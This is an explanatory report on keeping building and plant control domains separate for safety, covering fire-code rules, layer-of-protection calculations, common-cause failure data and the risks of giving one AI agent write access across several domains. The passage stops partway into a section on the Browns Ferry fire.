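# Separating control systems for safety, and the effect of general-purpose AI

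## What are control domains, and how are they kept apart?

A control domain is a set of sensors, controllers and actuators that serves one function, such as fire protection or ventilation, under its own authority. Large buildings and industrial sites have several, and designers often separate them so that a fault in the ventilation doesn't silence the fire alarm, or a thief with a door-system password can't cut the power. They do this with walls, cables, software rules or rules about who may touch what. The aim is independence, which means that the failure of one system doesn't make the failure of another more likely. Companies now sell AI systems that work across several domains at once, which puts new pressure on this practice.

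An imaginary hospital tower makes this concrete. It has twelve floors, with operating theatres on the third, a plant room on the roof and generators in the basement. It contains four domains:

- **Fire alarm.** Smoke detectors report to a fire panel in the lobby, which sounds the alarm and sends signals to other equipment.
- **Door security.** Badge readers send credentials to door controllers, which release the locks for people with the right permissions.
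- **Ventilation.** Controllers run the fans and dampers that keep wards comfortable and theatres clean.
- **Power.** When the mains supply drops, a controller starts the generators and switches the tower over to them.

In a fire, the hospital needs all four within the same few minutes. The alarm has to sound, escape doors have to open, the fans must not spread smoke, and patients on life support still need electricity.

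### One loop, and the systems above it

The smallest working part of a domain is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a sensor, a controller and an actuator acting on a physical process.

Suppose surgeons want an operating theatre at 20 °C, and a sensor measures 22 °C. The controller, a small computer above the ceiling, stores the target temperature (the set point) and a rule for turning the difference into a command. If the rule is to open the air damper by ten percentage points per degree, the controller commands it to open by a further 20 points. A motor, the actuator, turns the damper and more cool air enters. The next reading is lower, so the next correction is smaller. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result feeds back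 into the measurement. A fan that runs on a timer, whatever the temperature, is an open loop.

Loops can also be layered, with a supervisory loop supplying the set point for the loop below it, for instance to let an empty theatre warm up overnight. Stouffer and colleagues give cycle times for such loops that range from milliseconds to minutes.

A fault or an intruder can disrupt the theatre's temperature by falsifying the reading, changing the set point or the rule, commanding the motor directly, or cutting the electricity. Each of these needs a different barrier, which is one reason separation takes so many forms.

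Operational technology (OT) refers to computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment. Stouffer and colleagues include systems that leave the response to a person, such as a sensor that reports a forced door to a guard, who then walks over to look.

A building management system (BMS) is the OT that supervises a building's equipment. Operators use it to watch readings, change set points and receive alarms. Stouffer and colleagues, who call it a building automation system, list heating and ventilation, fire, electrical, lighting and access control among the systems it can run. A single BMS may therefore have some connection to all four of the tower's domains even before anyone adds AI. Older OT was isolated and used specialised hardware, but newer systems use ordinary computers and network protocols. NIST warned building owners in 2026 that the risk of cyberattack rises significantly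 as these networks join corporate networks and the cloud.

### Eight ways to be separate

Two domains can be separate in at least eight respects, and each blocks a different kind of trouble.

| Respect | Separate when the two domains have | Trouble that can reach both if they share it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | different rooms or floors | a burst pipe or a local fire |
| Wiring | their own cables and cable routes | a drill through a cable duct |
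| Power supply | their own circuits and batteries | a tripped breaker |
| Network | no common path for data | a flood of traffic, or an intruder |
| Software | different programs and operating systems | a bug or a bad update |
| Supplier | different manufacturers | a design flaw common to one product family |
| Credentials | different accounts and passwords | a stolen login |
| Staff | different people to program and maintain them | one person's misunderstanding |

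Real systems are nearly always separate in some ways and joined in others. The tower's fire panel and door controllers might come from different suppliers and run on different networks, yet hang on the same wall under the same water pipe. The ventilation and door systems might be on different floors, but one contractor might maintain both with the same password. A firewall separates two networks logically by filtering the traffic between them, though their data may still run through the same equipment cabinet. Stouffer and colleagues advise designers to consider where logical separation is enough and where they need physical separation.

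Two systems separated by an air gap, meaning they have no network connection, can still be linked in other ways. Siemens' *Managing Your Risk*, a 2017 white paper on plant safety and security, gives the example of an engineer who carries files to an isolated workstation on a USB stick and brings a virus with them. The paper also suggests building an air-gapped pair from a single supplier's range to save on spare parts and training, but the two systems would then share a supplier despite having separate networks. Calling two systems "separate" therefore tells an engineer little unless it is clear how they are separated and against which fault.

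### From air gap to common controller

Chemical plants and refineries have the most developed vocabulary for degrees of separation, because they have long run two control systems side by side. The basic process control system keeps the plant running normally. The safety instrumented system's only job is to bring the process to a safe state when normal control has failed, for example by closing a fuel valve when the pressure passes a limit. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, sorts the possible arrangements of the two systems into four architectures. It focuses on the logic solver, the computer that turns sensor readings into commands.

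In an *air-gapped* architecture, the two systems share nothing on the Association's list. Each has its own logic solver, network, input and output modules (the hardware where the field wires end) and engineering workstation (the computer on which engineers write and load the control programs). The two systems often come from different suppliers. The Association was already calling this architecture a "legacy concept" in 2017.

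An *interfaced* architecture adds a data link between the two logic solvers and changes nothing else. The link typically uses a simple serial cable or a protocol that cannot carry traffic to other networks.

In an *integrated* architecture, the two systems share a network. They keep separate logic solvers and input and output modules, though the hardware is often more alike. Some plants also use one engineering workstation, with the same tools, for both systems. In the version Siemens describes, a firewall divides the network into two zones and limits which stations can communicate across it.

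A *common* architecture runs normal control and safety in the same logic solver. Their input and output modules may be separate or may share a network and a rack. Some products have separate, dissimilar processors inside the shared unit. The Association found that integrated systems were becoming more widespread, but that few systems used common architectures.

The Association wrote these steps for process plants, but they apply fairly well to the tower. Suppose the fans have to stop when the fire panel detects smoke. With an air gap, someone hears the alarm and goes to the plant room to switch them off. With an interface, the panel opens a relay that stops the fans, and the connecting wire can carry no other message. With integration, the panel and the ventilation controllers exchange data over the building network, and a technician may program both from one laptop. With a common system,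 a single controller runs both the alarm and fan programs. Fire codes limit how far a real hospital can combine the two systems.

The degree of separation affects both the risk and the work of showing that the risk is acceptable. The Association takes several reasons for separation from the process-safety standard IEC 61511, including fewer failures from a shared cause and better protection against intruders. Another is that engineers change normal control programs far more often than safety programs, and in a common controller each change touches the machine that also holds the safety program. Separation also reduces the analysis needed, because two unconnected controllers are visibly separate, whereas someone has to demonstrate that the programs in a common controller are separate.

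Manufacturers reply that integrated systems cost less to run and keep control and safety independent through diverse hardware, protected safety programs and outside certification. Siemens sells such systems, so its confidence warrants some skepticism. The Association, whose guide is meant to make plant owners better-informed buyers, still accepts that integrated and even common designs can comply with the standard. It adds that certification does not fully address human factors, since one team may end up engineering, modifying and maintaining both systems.

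### Reading and writing

A connection between domains can give read access, which is permission to see a system's data, or write access, which is permission to change its settings or move its equipment. Write access matters much more for safety. A screen in the tower's control room that displays theatre temperatures and door states needs only read access. Changing a set point, opening a lock and loading a new program into a controller all need write access, though a mistake in some of these could do far more harm than in others.

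Designers can install a hardware one-way gateway that lets data out of the equipment network and nothing back in. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) encourages a similar pattern for AI systems, in which the operational technology network pushes data out to the AI without giving it persistent access to the network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the document with eight other agencies, and the nine represent seven countries. The agencies also want owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

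Read access is safer but can still cause harm, because people act on what they read. The chief technology officer of the automation company Honeywell Technologies said in an interview that about 90% to 95% of the alarms from the security and access-control system at Nvidia's California headquarters were false, and that eight or nine people per shift had to clear them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). Honeywell trained a language model to sort real alarms from false ones, and operators can open each classified alarm and mark whether they agree. If a model like that labels a forced-door alarm false and nobody checks, no guard goes to look, even though the model cannot operate any locks.

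### What an AI agent is

Most controllers run a fixed program, such as the theatre's damper rule or the ladder logic in a factory controller. Ladder logic is a set of conditions and responses that engineers write in advance and can test line by line. In a fixed program, the same readings and internal state always produce the same command.

An optimizer computes its commands while it runs. In model predictive control, a common research method for ventilation, the software uses a mathematical model of the building to search for the cooling schedule that minimises energy cost plus a penalty for discomfort over the next several hours, within limits such as maximum fan speed. It applies the first step of that schedule, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. An engineer may not be able to predict the schedule, but can tell in advance which equipment the optimizer can control, because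 its equations have variables for temperatures and fan speeds but none for door locks.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. The model is usually a large language model, which takes text as input and produces text, including instructions to other programs. If a nurse reports that theatre 3 is stuffy, for example, the agent could check the temperature history, search the maintenance manual, find an old work order about a sticking damper, lower the set point and book a technician, with each step depending on what the previous one found. Nobody wrote that sequence beforehand, and it may be different next time because, as CISA and its partners point out, engineers usually build some randomness into language models.

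An agent's tools limit what it can do. *OptAgent* (2026) describes 11 specialised agents for building operations, each with a configuration file that states its role and lists the tools it may call. One handles only heating and ventilation equipment, a restriction set by its tool list. The underlying model is general, so it can also work the locks if it is given a tool for them, with no new equations.

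Agents are too slow to replace the loops. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports response times of seconds to minutes per cycle, but ventilation loops need decisions within a second or a few seconds. An agent with write access would more plausibly operate above the loops, at the level of the BMS, and change their set points.

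Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies and graded how much authority each gave the model. At the lowest level, the model advises and a person decides. Above that, the model drafts something, such as a program or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before use. Higher up, it issues low-stakes commands on its own, such as comfort settings, and at the highest level it issues commands that directly affect safety, such as emergency ventilation. Four studies let the model issue low-stakes commands on its own, and none reached the highest level. Only four of the 66 were pilots, and none reported sustained operation. The review covers research only up to March 2026, and Neubauer and colleagues warn that published research lags behind engineering practice.

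In October 2026 Honeywell launched Forge Cognition, which places AI agents on top of the systems that heat, cool, secure and power buildings. The company promised agents that can "autonomously coordinate actions across existing systems". Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) lists manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, an operator override, and pilot sites that include a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and an American university. Honeywell has not yet made the autonomous mode available. Its technology chief told Lichtenberg that people would probably stay in the loop for two to three years, after which customers would decide when to switch.

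Suppose the hospital installs a system of this kind and later gives it write access to the fans, locks and breakers. The rooms, cables, batteries and suppliers would be as separate as before, but the commands would all come from one system. What is lost when one AI system can write to several domains?

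## Why are fire alarms kept separate from other building systems?

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) does not let designers combine a hospital's fire alarm with its building automation, energy management or security systems. The Veterans Health Administration's *Fire Protection Design Manual* (2023) explains that downtime in any of those systems would also take the fire alarm out of service. Suppose a software update takes the tower's BMS offline for an hour. Ward temperatures may drift by a degree or two, without harming anyone. If the same computer ran the fire alarm, the tower would have no smoke detection for that hour.

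The effect on a combined system would be the same whether the other system was down because of a planned update, a crash or an intruder. The VA also wants the alarm's wiring in its own conduit, and under the US electrical code, a hospital's fire panel goes on the branch of the emergency supply reserved for life safety.

The ban has changed little. An older version of the VA manual has almost the same wording, and a VA master specification from 2011 turned it into contract language.

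The US military has had a similar rule with more exceptions. Under the Unified Facilities Criteria's *Fire Protection Engineering for Facilities* (2016, last amended in 2021), a fire alarm had to be an independent, stand-alone system. Designers could connect it to security or energy-control systems for monitoring if it did not rely on them "for operation or reporting". A guard's screen could display the alarm, but the signal still had to reach the fire department if the guard's system failed. Batteries had to power the panel for 48 hours of normal monitoring and then 15 minutes of alarm. Even within fire protection, a gas extinguishing system needed a control panel that could work without the building's fire alarm.

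The exceptions grew over time. Unified Facilities Criteria's *UFC 3-600-01* (2006), the previous edition, allowed designers to merge the fire alarm with a mass notification system, which broadcasts warnings of events such as an attack. Moore (2007) reported that a military standard required such a system in every military facility. By 2021 designers had to merge the two wherever the military required mass notification. They could also let the alarm shut down ventilation units through the energy-control system if the fire rules did not require the alarm to control those units.

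The military has since cancelled that edition. In June 2026 it reissued 25 core volumes of its building criteria, cut them from 2,685 pages to 744, and removed most requirements that went beyond the International Building Code and normal industry practice. The US Army Corps of Engineers bulletin announcing the change, *Reformed Unified Facilities Criteria (UFC) and Modernized Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG)* (2026), doesn't show whether the stand-alone rule survived. Its examples are roof slopes, green-building certificates and protection against progressive collapse. The rule is the kind of requirement the reform targeted, because the ordinary US fire alarm code permits combined systems. Anyone relying on it should check the new text.

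### What the US fire alarm code allows

That ordinary code is NFPA 72, the National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code. The National Fire Protection Association writes it, and it becomes law wherever a state or city adopts a building code that refers to it. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Integrating Fire Alarm Systems*, a trade-magazine article from about 2009, explains that the code does not limit the types of system a designer can combine with a fire alarm. Such a combination system might share one network among the alarm, the ventilation, the lighting and the door locks. The code attaches conditions to the sharing:

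- Fire functions take priority over all others, except that mass notification may override them, because in an attack people may need different instructions.
- If another system shares the alarm's signalling circuit, the designer has to put a listed barrier gateway between them.
- Servers and routers in the path of a fire signal generally need a listing for fire alarm service.
- The alarm's control of other equipment must not interfere with detecting a fire, warning people or calling for help.

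"Listed" means a laboratory has tested the product for a stated use and entered it in a published directory. An office router would not normally qualify.

The code still permits combination systems, though its details have changed. Moore and Rietz explain in *NFPA 72*, a 2024 guide for facility managers, that the 2022 edition requires connections with ventilation to operate and be monitored in line with the Association's other standards. The 2025 edition places more emphasis on cybersecurity and on whether the system can survive a fire, but most jurisdictions will not apply it for some time, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *What you need to know about the 2025 edition of NFPA 72*.

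A gateway translates between the fire panel's own protocol and an open one, such as BACnet, that building controllers from many manufacturers can use. Three fire-protection consultants report in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Integration* that strict codes and listing requirements have kept most of this communication one-way. Through a one-way gateway, the building management system can receive an alarm from a third-floor detector but cannot silence it.

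A two-way gateway also lets messages into the fire alarm system. Some are useful, such as confirmation that a damper has closed, but the same path could carry a command to silence the alarm unless the gateway blocks it. Some manufacturers sell two-way gateways listed for use with their own equipment.

### One alarm in the hospital tower

No rule can isolate a fire alarm completely, because the alarm has to control other equipment. The Veterans Health Administration treats this as the alarm's secondary purpose, after alerting people. In Britain, a 2019 code of practice, BS 7273-6, covers the links between the alarm and smoke control, lifts, gas valves, fire shutters, electricity supplies, ventilation, emergency signs and pagers. The Fire Industry Association's *Guidance for BS 7273* (2020) sets out the code's provisions for each link.

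Suppose a fire starts in a linen store beside the lift lobby on the tower's third floor. The tower follows the VA's table of which detector triggers which action.

1. A smoke detector in the corridor signals the fire panel. The panel sounds a tone and flashes lights in that zone only, sends a voice message to staff elsewhere, and alerts the fire department. Hospital staff move patients away from a fire and evacuate the building only as a last resort, so the message has to bring helpers towards the zone. The VA keeps sounders out of operating theatres, but surgeons must still be able to hear the tone from outside.

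2. The panel signals the door controllers, which release the locked escape doors on the fire floor. Other doors have to do the opposite. When smoke reaches a detector beside the smoke-barrier doors, which normally stand open, the panel releases them so that they close.

3. Smoke enters a ventilation duct, and a detector there signals the panel. The panel stops the air handler and closes the dampers, whatever the BMS is commanding at the time. The corridor detector alone would not have done this. Dedicated exhaust fans keep running.

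4. A detector in the lift lobby signals the panel, which signals the lift controller. The lifts return to a designated floor and open their doors. If the smoke is in the lobby of the designated floor, a separate circuit sends them to an alternate floor.

5. If the fire reaches a lift machine room that has sprinklers, a heat detector makes the panel cut the lifts' power before the water arrives. The order depends on temperature: the VA normally specifies heat detectors that respond at 57 °C and sprinklers that open at 93 °C or higher. By then the lifts should already be standing at a safe floor with their doors open, so the cut should trap nobody.

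The rest of the tower keeps its electricity. The FIA notes that a fire alarm does not usually cut power to a whole building, and that a designer who isolates a circuit must also account for its backup supply. Otherwise the tower's generators could make the circuit live again.

At each step, the fire panel sends the command, which takes priority over the equipment's normal controls. Technicians use a hand-off-auto switch to run a fan by hand, turn it off or leave it to the building management system. According to consultants writing in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, when the fire and building systems are separate, the fire alarm's control must be ahead of this switch in the circuit so that a switch left in the wrong position can't override it.

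#### When a link fails

BS 7273-6 recommends that links to equipment that is critical in a fire fail in a safe condition. The ventilation link does this if the fans run only while a current flows through it, because a broken cable interrupts the current and stops the fans, just as an alarm does. If the panel instead sends a current to stop the fans, a broken cable leaves them running, even during an alarm. The FIA says that the cable needs a fire rating unless a cable fault has the same result as an alarm, so only the second design needs fire-rated cable.

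With the first version, a loose terminal can stop the air supply to an operating theatre when there is no fire. The consultants in Consulting-Specifying Engineer describe a faulty relay that could shut down a fan or close a damper without the fire panel showing an alarm or a fault.

If staff cannot practically operate the equipment in regular tests, BS 7273-6 also recommends monitoring the connection and showing a fault at the fire panel when the equipment is unavailable. The simplest link, a plain relay contact inside the panel, does not allow this because the panel cannot detect a break or short circuit in the wire beyond the contact. This kind of link can fail without anyone knowing, even though it is one-way.

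The breaker that cuts a lift's power needs its own electricity supply to operate. The Veterans Health Administration reports that in some buildings somebody had switched this supply off, so the heat detector would have worked but the lift would have kept its power. The VA now requires the fire alarm to monitor that supply, which must be independent of the lift controller.

A separate problem arises when the link works but the alarm is false. The FIA advises designers to reduce false alarms before they let the fire system shut down ventilation, for example by requiring two detectors to agree. Waiting for agreement takes time, and the two American authorities weigh that delay against the risk of false alarms differently. The Unified Facilities Criteria call for an initial setting of 20 seconds for the panel's verification of smoke alarms. The Veterans Health Administration forbids verification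 for detectors meant to give early warning.

Losing contact with the outside is easier to handle. A tower on a hospital campus might depend on a network to call staff from other buildings. The VA requires that, if that network fails, the tower's own panel can still sound a general evacuation signal and carry out its other functions, including those for doors, fans and lifts.

### Doors that unlock and doors that stay locked

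A lock is fail-safe if it opens when it loses power and fail-secure if it stays locked. Fire engineers want escape doors to open, and security staff want the door to the drug store to stay shut. Both groups might call their choice safe, so the FIA asks building owners to define "fail-safe" in their fire documents if the term covers anything besides fire, such as security.

The conflict is mild for doors that only need to keep people out, because a fail-secure lock can do that while a mechanical handle lets anyone inside leave. This doesn't work in a ward where the lock is meant to stop someone from leaving, for instance with a stolen baby. Hospitals were locking paediatric wards for this reason, and in 2009 the Association's *Life Safety Code*, NFPA 101, was changed to specifically permit it.

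The permission carries several conditions, which the Veterans Health Administration reproduces:

- Staff can readily unlock the doors at all times.
- The building has sprinklers throughout, and the locked space has either complete smoke detection or a constantly attended point inside it from which staff can unlock the doors.
- The locks open when they lose power.
- The smoke detectors and the flow of water in the sprinklers can each release the locks independently.

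This arrangement puts fire safety ahead of security, so a power cut unlocks the ward and the hospital needs another way to guard its door. A false alarm could have the same effect. In a note on a different kind of lock, which opens when someone approaches from inside, the VA points out that a fire alarm also allows entry into the secured area. An intruder who can trigger the alarm may not need to attack the door system, even if the two networks are completely separate, because of the required link from fire to security.

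Where staff open doors with access cards, the VA also requires a mechanical key release that cuts power to the lock directly, without relying on the card system's electronics. Staff in the area must carry the key. If staff unlock doors by remote control instead, the operator must be within sight of the doors, so a guard watching from a distant control room would not qualify. Staff who carry cards may not have a key to a locked fire-alarm pull station, so the VA recommends an unlocked one at the nurses' station inside a locked ward.

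### The case for integrated smoke control

Smoke control is more complex than stopping the fans. Some fans extract smoke, others raise the air pressure in a staircase to keep smoke out, and dampers open or close depending on where the fire is. Buildings often use their everyday ventilation equipment for this. The fire panel can take over the fans and dampers itself, or it can send an alarm signal to the BMS, which then runs the sequence.

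The consultants in Consulting-Specifying Engineer favour the BMS for buildings with complex smoke control, partly because the equipment has to operate in the right order. If a fan starts before its damper opens, it can damage the duct or build up so much pressure that people struggle to open the escape doors. In an integrated system, one controller controls the whole sequence.

They also describe an ordinary repair. An occupant complains about the heat, or about air whistling in a duct, and the building engineer finds that a fan has stopped. The engineer calls the ventilation contractor, who eventually traces the fault to the fire system's relay, so the engineer has to call the fire alarm contractor too. If the systems are integrated, the engineer can see on one screen what stopped the fan. One gateway can also replace hundreds of relays and sensors, as well as wire connections that could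 fail.

The BMS also makes fans easier to adjust, because it can set a different speed for each fire zone. Wind, temperature and leaks in the building all affect air pressure, so a stairwell fan chosen from the drawings may be too strong for the finished building.

These are practical advantages, but the article gives no cost figures or failure rates. According to the article, most resistance to integration comes from fear of the unknown, the desire to limit risk, and habit. The VA's objection is more specific. It concerns whether the life-safety part will keep working if another part fails, a question raised in the earlier article in Consulting-Specifying Engineer.

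For smoke control, the answer depends on how the designer divides the work between the fire panel and the BMS. If the fire panel handles detection and warning and the BMS only moves the air, a BMS failure leaves the tower with a working alarm but possibly no smoke extraction. That is a smaller loss than the one the VA describes, but it is still serious in a building full of patients who cannot walk out.

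Supporters of integration accept several safeguards. The International Building Code, which much of the United States has adopted, treats smoke control as a life-safety system, so an ordinary building management system (BMS) cannot be used for it. For smoke control, both the BMS and the fire alarm must be listed under the product standard UL 864, in a category for smoke control equipment called UUKL.

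According to Moore and Rietz, NFPA 92, the standard for smoke control, requires specific fire detectors to start the smoke-control sequence automatically. A manual pull station may not start a system whose response depends on the fire's location. Someone fleeing a fire on the third floor might pull the handle on the second, and the fans would then run as if the fire were on the second floor.

Designers write a matrix that gives the position of every fan and damper for each fire location, and testers check the equipment against it. The cancelled Unified Facilities Criteria required that matrix to include the functions of the firefighters' manual control station. Contractors had to document the wiring and logic between the fire and ventilation systems. They also had to supply a test plan with the design and update it before installation and again before the final tests.

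Testing continues after the building opens. BS 7273-6 recommends weekly tests (monthly in blocks of flats) of links to smoke control systems that protect escape routes. It also recommends inspections at least every six months. The FIA warns owners not to assume that a technician who services the fire alarm has also checked the equipment it controls, unless they have agreed this with the servicing company.

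The adjustable fan speeds also need protection. The consultants in Consulting-Specifying Engineer acknowledge that a later change to the settings could make the smoke control ineffective. They want owners to limit access to the programming, record when and why anyone changes it, and retest the system afterward. That procedure works when a technician adjusts the program a few times a year, but an AI system with write access to the settings could change them many times a day, too often for anyone to retest the smoke control after each change.

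## How much protection does independence give?

Fire codes require designers to keep systems separate, but they don't quantify how much safer that makes a building. Chemical engineers do estimate the benefit of independent safeguards, because they have to decide how many a furnace or a pressure vessel needs. They multiply the chances of each safeguard failing to get the chance that all of them fail. This is accurate only if the safeguards are independent, and even a small amount of dependence can cancel most of the benefit of a very good safeguard.

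### Multiplying the layers

The method is called layer of protection analysis. A protection layer is a safeguard that engineers credit with stopping or limiting an accident independently of the other safeguards. Engineers draw the layers as rings around the process. Normal control and operator supervision are nearest the centre. Alarms, relief valves and safety instrumented systems come next, then equipment that limits the damage, such as water sprays, and finally the plant's and town's firefighters. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) dates the method's first handbook to 2001, four years after people at a conference agreed that the field needed one.

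An analyst takes one accident scenario at a time, beginning with an initiating fault and the number of times a year it is likely to happen. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work at the moment it is needed. Purdue University presents the calculation as a simplified event tree, in which the accident happens only on the branch where every layer fails:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating fault × the probability of failure on demand of each layer

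The analyst compares the result with a target frequency and, if the result is too high, adds or improves layers. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016) notes that the method's rules, including the one on independence, guard against failures that depend on one another.

Suppose the hospital tower has a steam boiler in its basement. About once every ten years, the burner control fails and the burner keeps firing after the pressure passes its limit. A pressure cut-out should then close the fuel valve, but it fails 1 time in 100. (A real boiler also has a relief valve, which this example leaves out.) If the two failures are independent, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in a thousand years.

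Now suppose that 5% of the control faults also disable the cut-out, perhaps because both devices draw power from one supply or a technician miscalibrated both on the same visit. In the other 95%, the cut-out still fails 1 time in 100. The accident frequency becomes 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.00595 a year, or one accident every 168 years, which is about six times the earlier frequency.

Most of that figure, 0.005 a year, comes from the shared faults, which a better cut-out would not reduce. The table shows the average number of years between accidents for the same boiler with different cut-outs and amounts of sharing.

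| Control faults that also disable the cut-out | Cut-out fails 1 time in 10 | Cut-out fails 1 time in 100 | Cut-out fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 92 | 503 | 910 |
| 5% | 69 | 168 | 196 |
| 15% | 43 | 63 | 66 |

With 5% sharing, replacing a hospital's cut-out with one ten times as reliable lengthens the interval between accidents from 168 years to 196. With full independence, the interval would have gone from 1,000 years to 10,000. Sharing matters less for a mediocre cut-out, where 5% sharing shortens the interval only from 100 years to 69. As a rule of thumb, dependence doubles the accident rate once the shared fraction is about as large as the safeguard's own probability of failure. For a safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000, this happens when about 1 control fault in 1,000 is shared.

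### How often do failures come together?

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more systems from one shared cause. Engineers usually describe its likelihood with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. If a valve fails at a rate λ and its beta factor is β, it fails alone at a rate of (1 − β)λ and together with its redundant partners at a rate of βλ.

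Suppose the boiler has two identical fuel valves in series, so that either can stop the fuel, and each fails 1 time in 100. If their failures were independent, both would fail together 1 time in 10,000. With a beta factor of 5%, shared failures alone contribute 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and the total is about 1 in 1,700. With a beta factor of 12%, it is about 1 in 780. Adding the second valve therefore reduces the chance of failing to stop the fuel by a factor of about 17 with the 5% beta factor and about 8 with the 12% one, compared with 100 if failures were independent.

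It therefore matters a good deal whether the right value is 5% or 12%. For a long time the oil industry had little data of its own and relied on expert judgement and figures from nuclear plants. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and classified the failures with each installation's staff. They counted dangerous failures that no automatic check had caught, which typically come to light in a test or a real emergency, and identified those that had a shared cause and had turned up at the same time.

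| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Those in common-cause events | Beta factor in SINTEF's 2013 handbook | Beta factor suggested in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
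| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The suggested values are at least twice the old ones in every row, but they are quite uncertain. The transmitter data included 54 failed level sensors, 13 of which failed in three events, with nine in one event and two in each of the others. Counting every failed sensor gives a beta factor of 24%, counting each event as a pair gives 13%, and a third method that assumes a group size gives 18%. Hauge and colleagues settled on 15% for all transmitters. They also counted valves that failed together while protecting different parts of a plant, which raises the estimates. Results also varied widely between installations, from 5% to 40% for shutdown valves.

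The direction of the result is much more certain than the exact figures, because even the lowest of the three estimates was above the handbook value for every type of equipment. Many earlier calculations therefore seem to have overestimated how much protection redundant equipment gives.

Fire dampers, which hospitals also have, performed worst. Six dampers on one air inlet failed a test together and failed again two years later, apparently without anyone having investigated the cause. Nine other failures, in three events, came from unsuitable actuators, solenoids or motors. On one installation, every recorded dangerous damper failure was part of a common-cause event.

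Hauge and colleagues explain such events as a root cause combined with a coupling factor. The root cause might be a calibration mistake, and the coupling factor might be that one technician calibrates every level sensor on a vessel. Anything that joins two domains, such as a shared room, supplier or maintenance contractor, is also a coupling factor. Engineers can address the root cause, for instance by training the technician, or break the coupling by moving the sensors apart or using two different kinds. One drawback of using different kinds is that technicians work on each less often and know it less well.

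These data have two gaps that matter for control domains. First, they cover sensors, valves and dampers but not logic solvers, the computers between them. The plants didn't tag their logic components in a way that allowed a count, and there were few failures. For these computers, engineers still depend on methods such as a checklist in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which gives 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues found the checklist rather insensitive, because better separation between redundant components may not change the result at all unless several other scores improve too.

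The other gap is that a beta factor describes similar components that fail for the same reason, not one component that several systems share or a failure that spreads from one system to the next. During a fire on one installation, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. They all took hydraulic power from one unit, which had just been overhauled and probably still had air in its lines. Hauge and colleagues say that a reliability model should ideally treat such a unit as a separate source of failure. The same reasoning applies to a controller that serves two domains, because no beta factor for the equipment below it will account for a malfunction in the controller itself.

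### What engineers may claim for the control system

The 61508 Association lists five reasons that IEC 61511 gives for keeping the safety instrumented system separate from the basic process control system: fewer shared failures, better protection against intruders, freedom to change the control system, less analysis, and easier validation and assessment of the safety system.

Of the reasons for separation, only the reduction in shared failures appears directly in the multiplication. The others mostly concern keeping a plant safe through decades of modifications and checking that it has stayed safe.

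The standard also limits how much engineers may rely on the ordinary control system as a safeguard. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has contributed to the American committee on the standard since 1994, explained these clauses in a podcast recorded in January 2025. The control system does not have to be designed to the safety standard, and an analyst may claim a risk reduction of at most 10 for a protection layer in it, which means assuming that the layer fails at least 1 time in 10.

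A second limit concerns how many roles the control system can play in one accident scenario. Marszal's example is an industrial furnace that heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst, and in some refinery units they contain flammable and toxic material at very high pressure. The control system might appear in this story in three places:

- A fault in its flow control loop might be what stopped the flow.
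- It might raise the alarm that tells an operator the tubes are too hot.
- It might turn the flame down to a minimum when it detects low flow, which keeps the tubes cool enough without the long restart that follows a full shutdown.

The standard allows the control system at most two roles. If the control system caused the problem, the analyst can credit either the alarm or the turned-down flame. If something else caused it, such as a pump with a manual switch, the analyst can credit both. Marszal adds that in the first case the turned-down flame probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because it relies on the same flow sensor as the loop that failed.

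The cap exists because the layers share parts. Suppose each protection layer fails 1 time in 10 because of its own sensors, wiring and outputs, and all the layers depend on one processor that fails 1 time in 1,000 (an invented figure). Two layers together fail with a probability of about 0.001 + 0.01, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 90. Three layers fail with a probability of about 0.001 + 0.001, a factor of 500, where full independence would give 1,000. Adding more layers can never raise the factor above 1,000, because the processor alone fails 1 time in 1,000. Marszal reports a similar pattern from more detailed models, in which two layers that share only the processor can reach a combined factor of 100, but layers that share it cannot reach 1,000.

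Even the factor of 100 depends on separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices. A spare processor on standby doesn't count as independent. It takes over only when the system detects a fault in the main processor, so an undetected fault leaves the main processor in control. The two processors also share parts, such as the built-in software and the circuit board that connects them.

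### The Browns Ferry fire

An analyst can only account for the shared parts that someone has noticed. The reactors at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had several cooling systems and backups, but the cables for these systems ran close together.

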